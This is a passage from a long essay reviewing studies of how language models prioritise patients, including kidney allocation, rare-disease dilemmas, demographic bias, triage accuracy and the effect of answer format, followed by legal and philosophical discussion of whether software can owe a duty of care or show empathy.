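The models were no longer reluctant to flip a coin when the patients differed only in how much they were to blame. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 set-ups. In its cases, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 from people in the original human study.

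When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 per cent of the human participants chose A, 3.2 per cent chose B, and the rest left it to chance. The models left it to chance in 82.6 per cent of responses. They also rated it more unfair to decide by B's habit, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. A few models were exceptions, including Llama 4 Scout, which gave the kidney to A almost every time.

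B's knowledge of the risks affected the models' answers much more than people's. If B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure, the models rated B's responsibility for the disease at 5.07 out of 7. If B didn't know and had no easy way to find out, the rating fell to 2.08, and the share of model responses that gave A the kidney fell from 24.2 to 7.5 per cent. Human ratings of responsibility moved by only 0.41 across the same conditions. With extended reasoning, most models rated B as more responsible but were slightly more likely to choose between the patients at random.

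Hosseini and colleagues attribute these models' readiness to randomise to the similarity of the patients. A and B are identical except for the habit, and the text makes its medical effects equal. In the earlier kidney study, which all three researchers also worked on, the patients differed in ways that could count as reasons, such as age and general health. The wording of the third option made little difference. Five retested models chose it in 79 per cent of responses when it was "decide randomly" and in 74 per cent when it was "flip a coin".

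That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the earlier models also favoured the lighter drinker when drinking was the only difference between the patients. They may have treated drinking as a sign that the new kidney would not last, a possibility the second study ruled out with its statement about medical effects. Most of the models in the second study were also newer. Testing the same models with and without that statement would show which of these differences matters.

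Models also favoured equality in a study of rare diseases, though there it meant equal shares of resources rather than equal chances. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 short cases, each with two options that favoured different principles. They measured how often each model chose a principle when it was on offer. Justice had the highest rate in every model, from 57 to 70 per cent. Equal distribution of resources made up the largest part of these choices, ahead of priority for patients in greater need, although its lead may partly reflect how many cases offered it.

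The researchers define "equal distribution" unusually, as the question of whether a treatment costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it uses up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that favors equality may therefore be refusing one patient an expensive drug for the sake of everyone else who depends on the budget. This is closer to weighing one patient against many than either kidney study, where only two patients compete.

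The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. In responses from three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher when the case named an individual decision-maker than when it named a committee. If a model chose autonomy in 40 per cent of committee cases, for example, it would choose it in 79 per cent of cases with an individual. The odds of choosing beneficence were 4.2 times higher with an individual, and 3.5 times higher with a medical team, than with a committee.

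Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but they didn't test the same case with different decision-makers. Committees tend to face different problems from the ones patients decide for themselves. Of 357 responses to cases involving justice, 324 were about a committee and only six about an individual, so the models may have been responding to the problem rather than the decision-maker's role. Roles can still matter, since a model may give opposite advice about growth hormone when it plays a doctor than when it plays an insurer.

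### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in whom they compared the models with, which answers they allowed and which models they tested.

| Study | Human comparison | Answers allowed | Models include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | 25 American physicians | Either option, with reasons | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | "A" or "B" only | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet |
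| Dickerson and colleagues | Lay participants | Either patient, in one experiment also a coin flip | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Participants in an earlier study | Either patient or a random choice | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

The clearest conflict between the studies is probably due to their choice of cases. Justice came first for GPT-5 in the rare-disease study, but it made up only 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's value profile in VALUEPRISM, compared with 68 per cent for beneficence. Most of the justice cases in the rare-disease study put a committee in charge of scarce resources, while VALUEPRISM most often sets a patient's autonomy against avoiding harm. A model could easily favour the budget in the first kind of case and the patient's health in the second, much as a doctor might when sitting on a hospital committee and then when treating a patient.

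Without a human comparison, nobody can say whether a 70 per cent win rate for justice is high. Doctors or patients might have chosen justice just as often in the same 208 cases, especially since a language model wrote the cases. Zhao and colleagues plan to present them to clinical ethicists and rare-disease specialists.

Forced choices also rule out much of what good clinicians do when they face a dilemma, such as asking the family another question, trying a treatment for three days or calling a colleague. VALUEPRISM deliberately excludes such compromises because they would make the answers hard to compare. A model that picks a side in these cases may or may not handle the same problem more flexibly in a real conversation.

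Many of these models have newer versions, which can give different results. In July 2026 Chandak and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share for autonomy was 12 per cent, up from 6 per cent with GPT-5.2, and the share for justice was 6 per cent, down from 14. These changes brought the model just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

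### Patients' social groups

None of the four studies tested whether a model chooses differently when it learns a patient's race, income or sexuality. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The medical facts were the same in every version of a case, but one version had no social label and the others described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich.

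The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often as the cases warranted. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often recommended basic tests or no tests for those with low or middle incomes.

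The bias doesn't always work against the disadvantaged patient. A homeless patient might benefit from a higher urgency rating if he needs it. But in a full emergency department, that rating moves another patient back in the queue. Similarly, when the scanner is busy, a recommendation based on income can decide who uses it. The models rated patients one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would choose the richer of two patients for a single bed.

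Social labels can also change a model's ethical priorities. In *Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions* (2025), Vera Sorin and colleagues added these labels to 100 medical dilemmas and found that the answers of all nine models shifted. High-income labels led to more utilitarian choices, and labels for marginalised groups led to more choices that favoured autonomy. A value profile based on cases without these labels may therefore not hold for every patient who uses the model.

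### One patient against several

None of the four studies varied the number of patients on each side, so they also leave out the simplest version of the problem. The nearest tests come from outside medicine. Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) asked four models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Like people, the models generally preferred to save more lives, but their preferences tended to be more extreme than people's. All four models are now several generations old.

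In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested language models on dilemmas in which doing the most good meant breaking a moral rule. The models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked whether to hold back instead of whether to act.

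Neither experiment shows what a model would do with Foot's drug, which can save one patient or five without anyone having to injure the others. A direct test could use the two-dose case and vary the number of patients, their chances of survival and the years they stand to gain. If a model switched from treating A to treating B and C at a certain point, researchers could calculate the bonus it implicitly gives to each life saved, which none of these studies measured.

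### Should models agree with people?

Researchers often treat a difference between a model's choices and people's as a fault in the model. Such differences matter because people have to live with the results, and many would object to a system whose priorities they don't share. But popular choices can also be unfair. If most participants had favoured patients of their own race, a model should not copy them.

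The random choices in the blame experiment are a good test of this standard. Even Parfit saw some merit in a coin toss when there is one patient on each side and their prospects are equal. The models disagreed with most lay participants here, but clinicians disagree among themselves about whether unhealthy habits should count. Hosseini and colleagues accept that there is no consensus and say they are describing the difference, not endorsing either side.

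They do see a practical danger in partial agreement between a clinician and a model. A clinician who reads in the model's reasoning that Patient B is responsible for his illness, and agrees, may expect the model to put Patient A first. She could then misjudge what it will recommend in other cases. This danger exists whichever patient should come first, and a hospital can reduce it by testing the model's final choices as well as its reasoning.

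Another possible standard is that a model should reflect how much people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing users several defensible answers and how common each one is. A model could instead vary its own answers to match the split. If doctors divided 18 to 7 on a dilemma, it would give the minority answer 28 per cent of the time, but then two identical patients could get different advice by chance. Telling both patients about the split would give them the same information and leave the decision to them.

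This works well when a patient is choosing her own treatment, since her values can settle the matter. It helps less in deciding who gets the last bed in a unit, because Webster and Suarez may each prefer the answer that favours them. Someone still has to decide, and it is then an advantage that the model follows a rule consistently, provided the hospital can defend that rule.

### One model and millions of patients

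A doctor's unusual priorities affect only her own patients, but a popular model can give the same advice to millions. Suppose a million people face a dilemma on which doctors split 18 to 7. If each asked one doctor, about 720,000 would hear the majority view and 280,000 the minority view. Anyone who asked two doctors would have a 40 per cent chance of hearing both. If they all asked a model that always gives the same answer, they would all hear only one view, even if they asked again.

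These numbers may overstate the loss. The 280,000 patients got the minority advice because of which doctor they happened to see, not because it suited them. The models in VALUEPRISM also usually mentioned the principles on both sides before choosing one, so an attentive reader could find the case for the other option. The effect on care also depends on how many people act on the advice, which Chandak and colleagues did not measure. Still, a patient who hears two doctors disagree learns that she has a real choice, and she may not realize this if she gets a confident recommendation from one model.

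Consulting several models would restore some of the variety, since their value profiles differ about as much as the physicians' do. But someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their votes, and both decisions would affect which values prevail. Another option is to adjust a single model to each patient's priorities. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether this can work, and cite evidence that current models are hard to steer this way.

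Uniform advice also makes a model's priorities easier to change. A hospital may take years to notice and correct a doctor's skewed judgement, while a developer can correct a model for all its users at once. A developer can also change the model's priorities by accident. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave different recommendations on 12 per cent of the test, and a hospital that switched from one to the other would have no reason to expect this unless it had tested both on the same dilemmas.

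## How safely do AI systems triage patients in practice?

A hospital that accepted a model's priorities would still need to know whether the model can identify patients in danger. Researchers have mostly tested whether a system can judge how urgently one patient needs care, which is simpler than choosing who gets the last bed.

### Two kinds of error

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Under-triage mostly harms the patient, whose treatment comes too late. Much of the harm from over-triage falls on other people, because someone who could have waited takes a bed or a doctor's time ahead of them. Making a system more cautious usually reduces under-triage and increases over-triage, so a developer deciding how cautious to make it is already weighing one patient against many.

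A triage system can be accurate on average and still make the most dangerous errors. Suppose 1,000 people ask a system for advice, and 20 need an ambulance while the rest can safely stay at home. A system that told everyone to stay at home would be correct for 98 per cent of them but would miss every emergency. The California nurses in Dana Sax's study underestimated the urgency of only about 3 per cent of visits, but that was still roughly 176,000 visits.

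Recent chatbots under-triage high-risk patients at a higher rate than other patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. A third of the responses concerned high-risk cases, but these accounted for more than half of each model's under-triage.

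| Model | Under-triage, all responses | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

Each high-risk figure comes from only 50 responses, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8 per cent is four errors. *Large language models for late-life depression* reported higher rates, with ChatGPT under-triaging 10 per cent of cases, Gemini 16 per cent and the Chinese model Doubao 22 per cent.

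The mix of cases also affects the score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89 per cent of the time. Half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50 per cent. The same program would score much lower on questions from the public, because most of them are not about emergencies.

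### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health adviser for the public, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies.

Researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests, and varied the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether friends had played down the symptoms. That made 960 prompts. For each one, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had already set the right answers. Half of the prompts had only one right answer, and ChatGPT Health chose it about two-thirds of the time. It did well on the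 middle levels, choosing correctly for 93 per cent of patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77 per cent of those who needed one within two days. At the extremes, it was right for only 35 per cent of patients who could stay at home and 48 per cent of emergencies.

The 52 per cent is 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one response, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it. It missed no emergencies in 128 further responses covering four textbook cases, including stroke and anaphylaxis. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but better evidence that it can miss one when recognising it depends on judging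 how the patient's condition is likely to develop. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few such cases.

Most of the over-triage would burden clinics more than hospitals. ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency of 65 per cent of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

Irrelevant details also changed its responses. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis help appeared all 16 times when the description left out laboratory results. The banner never appeared when the description included normal results, even though normal blood tests don't make such a patient any safer.

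### How much the answer format matters

The test allowed only a single letter from A to D as an answer, with no clarifying questions. People don't normally use a chatbot this way, so Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues repeated the test in four formats in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the 60 basic cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

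| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural conversation improved the models' performance. The revised version no longer makes this claim in general, because free text made the measured results slightly worse overall and much worse for emergencies. Free text did help in a separate asthma case that the researchers wrote themselves. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in words.

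Much of the 50 per cent depends on how the researchers scored conditional advice. Models often told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two language models acting as judges had to put each answer in a single lettered category, and they often counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". They rated no free-text answer to the four emergencies as less urgent than that. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, and disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

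This weakens the 52 per cent further, because most of it came from asthma, but it does not show that the models' advice was safe. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept. The models under-triaged the asthma case without test results at least some of the time in every format. A conditional plan also depends on the patient having a meter and reading to the end. The researchers think the most important missing experiment is one that lets the model ask questions and get scripted answers before being scored.

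*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, looked for the source of the format effect inside three small open models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. Its scores were close to perfect (0.95 to 1.00) whether the model was about to give a letter or write freely. The medical signals the researchers had identified were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter. At that point, signals linked to the multiple-choice instructions dominated.

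This suggests that some errors arise when a model turns its reading of a case into an answer. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, and this one had only 60 cases to learn from. The format had no consistent effect. With patients' wording, free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10 in a larger one from the same family, so a hospital can't correct for the format by adding a fixed number of points to a test score.

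### When members of the public ask

All these tests gave the model a complete description of the case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the description to people instead. They asked each of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being in one or two of ten medical situations, say what might be wrong, and choose between five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

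When given the full case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time but chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time. So a model may identify a patient's condition and still be wrong about how soon they need help. People who used the models did worse on both measures, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group was better at naming conditions and about as good at choosing the right action.

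In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but participants often left it out of their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

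The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or more confusedly. The models are also old. Newer ones may draw out more of the missing information, since 37 per cent of the free-text answers in the six-model replication included at least one direct question to the patient. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that users will get results as good as a model's score on complete cases. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than the human participants.

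### A simulated emergency department

MIRA is an AI agent that can take a history, order tests, make a diagnosis and plan treatment in an electronic record system. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested it on past patient records from a Boston hospital. A second language model played each patient, using only what the notes said about the illness. On 311 cases, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for four board-certified German physicians and 71.1 per cent for a group of six that included four residents.

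All these patients had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, and had been admitted to hospital. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about picking out the few seriously ill patients in a waiting room. The physicians may also have been at a disadvantage because the system had no ready-made panels of blood tests, so they had to select each test individually. They requested 28 per cent of the tests in the original records, while MIRA requested 51 per cent. MIRA's underlying models might have been trained on some of the records, although the researchers think this is unlikely.

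A smaller experiment came closer to triage. MIRA had to decide whether to admit 80 constructed patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. It admitted all 38 who needed a bed and nine of the 42 who could have gone home. With so few patients, a system that misses as many as 8 per cent of necessary admissions could still admit all 38 by luck. The nine unnecessary admissions would matter little in a quiet hospital, but in a full one they would take beds from other patients, whom the experiment did not include.

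MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now several generations old, so a version built on newer models might do better. Ferber and colleagues want such agents tested in prospective studies in real hospitals first, and say they should not currently replace health professionals.

### The Kenyan trial

The strongest evidence from real care comes from 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training see most patients. Michigan Public (2026) described one officer, Njeri, who heard a murmur in an infant's heart and says an AI tool that checks her work helped her. On any other day, she says, the child "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

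Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a generative AI decision support tool in a randomised trial. They assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher with the tool, and that appropriate treatment plans were also more likely.

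The tool did not clearly improve patients' health. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool and the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the non-AI group.

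Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect could range from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one more. Most people with a minor infection recover regardless of what a clinician records, so better diagnoses may have had little chance to improve outcomes within two weeks. Six patients died during the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

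The officers could ignore the tool's advice and often did, so the trial tested the tool as decision support. It doesn't show what would have happened if the tool alone had decided which children went home.

### Singapore's risk score

The Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), a triage tool developed in Singapore, uses machine learning to estimate the risk of death for patients arriving at an emergency department. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues report in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* that two studies of past records found it predicted deaths well. Its developers then decided that a randomised trial before introducing SERP was not feasible, because the tool interacts with clinical judgement in a way that complicates the blinded arm. They considered evaluating it during use instead.

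In a blinded trial, the people involved don't know who is getting the treatment being tested. That works for a pill but not for a triage score, which can help only if a nurse sees it and decides how far to rely on it. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues defend continuous evaluation as ethical, partly because emergency departments already expose patients to overcrowding and delay, so a new tool can be an improvement without being free of risk.

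Some randomised trials are possible even where blinding is difficult. The researchers in Kenya randomised officers who knew whether they had the tool. A triage score is harder to test because moving one patient up the queue moves others back. Researchers could account for this by randomising whole departments, or alternate weeks, and recording what happened to everyone who came in. Monitoring alone would make it harder to tell whether fewer deaths were due to the score, extra staff or a mild flu season.

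### Compared with what?

An AI system whose error rate would be unacceptable in a well-staffed hospital might still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise see nobody. Hashem Zikry, the emergency physician who wrote in the Los Angeles Times and works for an AI care company, argues that cost and doctor shortages leave many Americans "choosing between AI and nothing". The shortage is far worse in sub-Saharan Africa, which Agweyu and colleagues say has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

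Critics fear that this comparison will justify a lower standard of care for the poor. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta writes that India must avoid "AI-only care for those unable to afford a doctor". Governments may also feel less pressure to train and pay clinicians if a chatbot is available, which could leave people who previously had no care permanently dependent on the chatbot.

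This dispute is partly about facts. In these studies, Bean's control group comes closest to people with no professional help, and participants given chatbots were no better than that group at deciding where to seek care. But all the participants could search the internet, and chatbots might do more for people who can't read well or have no good source in their own language. Lack of access is also only part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. This estimate supports helping clinicians more than it supports replacing them.

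The moral disagreement remains even if the system helps. Someone with no other option has a good reason to use a chatbot that is right more often than they would be alone, but that doesn't mean the chatbot is all their government owes them, or that its developer needs less evidence before offering it to them. Zikry and Gupta disagree less about testing than their starting points suggest. Zikry wants independent proof of safety before deployment, and Gupta would expand the use of clinical AI after testing it on Indian patients.

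The comparison with no care, whatever its merits for a rural patient with a fever, doesn't help justify letting a system allocate the last intensive care bed, because Dr Goodwill is already there to make that decision. A system that replaced her would have to do better than she does, or at least as well at lower cost, and one of her two patients would still go without the bed.

### Outcomes nobody has measured

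None of these studies followed real patients while a system alone decided who waited. The chatbot tests used written cases, MIRA treated simulated patients, and the Kenyan officers made the final decisions. SERP's published results came from patients whom staff had already triaged without it.

Such a study would need to count harm to the patients the system moved back as well as benefit to those it moved forward. Suppose a new score identifies 50 patients a month whom nurses would have left waiting, and two of them survive because of it. If three other patients die because they waited longer, the score has caused one more death than it prevented, but a review of the 50 would show only the two lives saved. The three deaths would be hard to attribute to the score because each patient might have died anyway.

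## Can a system without emotions be held to a duty of care?

Even if a hospital ran such a study and found that fewer patients died when software managed the queue, some doctors and philosophers would still object that a program cannot care about the patients. The "care" in "duty of care" means carefulness, not affection, so this is not a legal objection, although the phrase makes it sound like one.

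Whether a system can owe a patient anything is a separate question from whether it can perform as well as a competent clinician. A third question is whether patients lose something if the system performs well but feels nothing.

### What courts expect of a clinician

In the 1957 English case of Bolam, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Later judges added that the practice must stand up to logical scrutiny. American courts also compare what a doctor did with what a competent practitioner would have done. None of these tests depends on how the doctor feels about the patient. A surgeon who despises her patient is not negligent if she operates competently, and a surgeon who leaves a swab inside her patient probably is, however fond of him she may be.

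A lack of emotion matters to negligence only if it makes a system's conduct worse. Researchers can test that, and the triage studies so far have had mixed results. The negligence standard is also loose for choices between patients. Scully would give the last bed to Webster and Goldberg would give it to Suarez, and a court could well find that responsible doctors support either choice. A program that picked either patient might meet the standard, but that would do little to show that its trade-off was right.

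One part of the standard does depend on knowing the individual. In Montgomery, a 2015 case about a risky birth, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. They must also mention a risk if they ought to realise that the particular patient would care about it. A system that took over this task would have to find out what worries the patient, which blood tests won't show.

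### Who can owe the duty

Hospitals owe duties of care although they feel nothing. In 2010 a man with a head injury went to an emergency department in Croydon, south London. A receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, but a triage nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He left after 19 minutes and later suffered permanent brain damage. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the NHS trust running the hospital had owed him a duty to take care not to mislead him about the wait. If a chatbot at the front desk had given him the same answer, the trust would presumably still have owed him that duty.

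The trust could owe this duty because it is a legal person, meaning it can own money, make contracts, and be sued. Software is not a legal person. If a ranking program wrongly put Suarez last, his family could not sue it, and no regulator could strike it off. The family would have to sue the hospital, a doctor or the manufacturer, under liability rules that differ between countries. A hospital can hold software to a standard by testing it and withdrawing it if it fails, but hospitals do the same with ventilators, which owe patients no duty of care.

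Legislators could change this without deciding whether software has feelings. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed people to act for it. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the EU never adopted it. Such a status would help Suarez's family only if the system had money or insurance. Otherwise it might help the manufacturer more, because the family could be left suing a system that couldn't pay.

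Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, makes a similar argument about moral duties. He thinks care requires responding to a patient's needs as they change and attending to her as a particular person. Someone must also be answerable to others for how those needs are interpreted, ranked and met. In his example, a discharged patient gets automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs and sound kind, but no professional is there to notice what the patient leaves out, or to answer for missing it. Wagner accepts AI that assists clinicians as long as they remain answerable and it doesn't replace them.

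A hospital could meet much of this objection by naming a clinician to answer for each automated decision, although she would need enough time and information to do it properly. But Wagner also thinks genuine care involves being unable to remain indifferent to someone, and naming a responsible person doesn't provide that.

### Emotion as knowledge and as motive

Doctors traditionally aimed for "detached concern", which meant recognising patients' feelings without sharing them. They believed sharing them would cloud their judgement and wear them out. Halpern (2017) argues that detached doctors miss information. Studies of recorded consultations found that patients hint at emotional subjects, often with a gesture, before they talk about them. Patients then say more if the doctor responds to the hint.

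Halpern describes an oncologist whose young patient has had surgery for early breast cancer. The patient has more than a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a recurrence even without more treatment, but she wants the most aggressive treatment, despite its long-term risks. The oncologist picks up some of her anxiety and becomes curious about it. She comes to understand that the patient feels cursed and, having been unlucky once, expects to be among the 5 per cent. When the patient recognises this as fear, she cries, and later reconsiders.

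Knowing why a patient agreed to treatment could sometimes remove the need for a trade-off. A frail man might agree to intensive care only because he is afraid of disappointing his daughter. A doctor who learned this could spare him treatment he doesn't want and free the bed for someone else. A program that worked only from his records would rank him alongside patients who do want it.

The evidence shows that patients talk more to doctors who seem attuned to them, but a good actor might get the same response without feeling anything. Doctors who seem empathetic may also have more time or easier patients. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people told virtual agents more than they told other people, because they worried less about being judged.

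Feelings also give a doctor a reason to act when nobody has told her to. A doctor who badly wants her patient to live may go back at the end of a shift to check a result, even though no protocol requires it. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) distinguishes recognising an emotion from sharing it and from wanting to help. It warns that a system that can only recognise emotions could resemble a psychopath, who reads people well and feels no remorse.

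The comparison is a little unfair to software, which has no obvious wish to exploit anyone and won't skip a check because the hour is late. It works better as a warning about the people who set the software's goals. For example, a company could use a system that recognises fear either to calm a patient or to sell her a scan.

### Is empathy part of care itself?

Montemayor and colleagues go further and argue that empathic AI is either impossible or unethical. They think simulated empathy misleads patients because it triggers responses people normally have to someone who is really in tune with them. Telling patients they are talking to software would remove the deception, but another problem would remain. Health services are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human attention, and if they call software empathetic, patients may come to expect less from people. Montemayor and colleagues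 would accept a program that works like a "smart journal" and gives people feedback on their feelings, as long as nobody calls it empathy.

This worry about expectations is plausible, and it applies even to a system that patients like. The claim that empathic AI is impossible is harder to defend. Montemayor and colleagues say this claim does not depend on whether AI is conscious, because giving empathy requires close attention to someone else but no particular inner experience. Only the recipient has to feel something. By that standard, a system that followed a patient's changing mood closely enough would seem to qualify as empathic.

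They answer that a program has no agency or motives of its own, so it can help a patient only by accident. But if a system responds well in thousands of varied tests, its success is hardly luck. "Accidental" can then only mean that the system doesn't help for the patient's sake, and the two sides already disagree about whether that matters when the help is good.

Another approach is to make compassion a duty. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, lists it among five duties of clinicians, alongside communication, recognition, respect for autonomy and creating trust. She supports AI as an assistant to clinicians but rejects it as a replacement, partly because of its limited capacity for compassion. If compassion means feeling something, this duty is much stricter than anything negligence law enforces. Dr Goodwill might treat both her patients perfectly at the end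 of a long night and be too tired to feel anything for either. It seems harsh to say she has wronged them. Compassion may be better understood as something we hope for in doctors, and give them time for, than as something they owe on every shift.

### Regret for the patient who lost

Whoever gets the last bed, Dr Goodwill will probably regret what happens to the other patient, even if she chose well. Tuvida (2026), in *Beyond Moral Regret*, distinguishes this regret from guilt, which presupposes that someone was at fault. He draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that other people make a claim on us before we weigh reasons. If Webster gets the bed, Suarez still has a claim on Dr Goodwill, who has failed to meet it because she couldn't. Tuvida calls her regret "a mark of fidelity to the person who cannot be saved".

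In a ranking program, Suarez simply has the lower score. That may not trouble some utilitarians, who judge actions only by how much good they do. Tuvida notes that in the simplest form of utilitarianism, regret is irrational when the doctor has done the most good she could. A more careful utilitarian might still want doctors to feel regret, because a doctor who felt none after such choices could become careless about them.

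Regret may also lead Dr Goodwill to do more for Suarez. She might visit him, ring other hospitals about a bed, or press management for more staff. A hospital could require most of this without relying on anyone's feelings, for example by having software list every refused patient for review the next morning. That would be more dependable than a doctor's conscience after a bad week, but the software would cover only what its designers had thought of. Suarez's family might also reasonably want to hear from someone who had faced the choice, and an automated apology would not give them that.

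Regret can also do harm. Tuvida cites research suggesting that longer deliberation tends to make regret worse, and warns that doctors who hold themselves responsible for everything risk burning out. A doctor still upset about turning a patient away yesterday might admit the next one too readily, which could harm a third. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that sparing people such burdens can be a reason to give tragic choices to machines. Tuvida objects that a doctor who defers to a triage system is still responsible for the patient who dies, and is only hiding this from herself.

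That seems too severe for hospitals where a separate triage officer decides. A doctor who argued for Suarez and lost has hardly abandoned him, and the officer who refused him can still regret it. If software made the decision, perhaps nobody would think of it as their own.

### The case for deciding without emotion

The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues showed in 1995 how empathy for one person can harm others. Students heard an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill girl they didn't know was fictional. They could then move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with stronger claims. About three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those asked to stay objective. This difference is much larger than the usual effect of merely identifying a victim.

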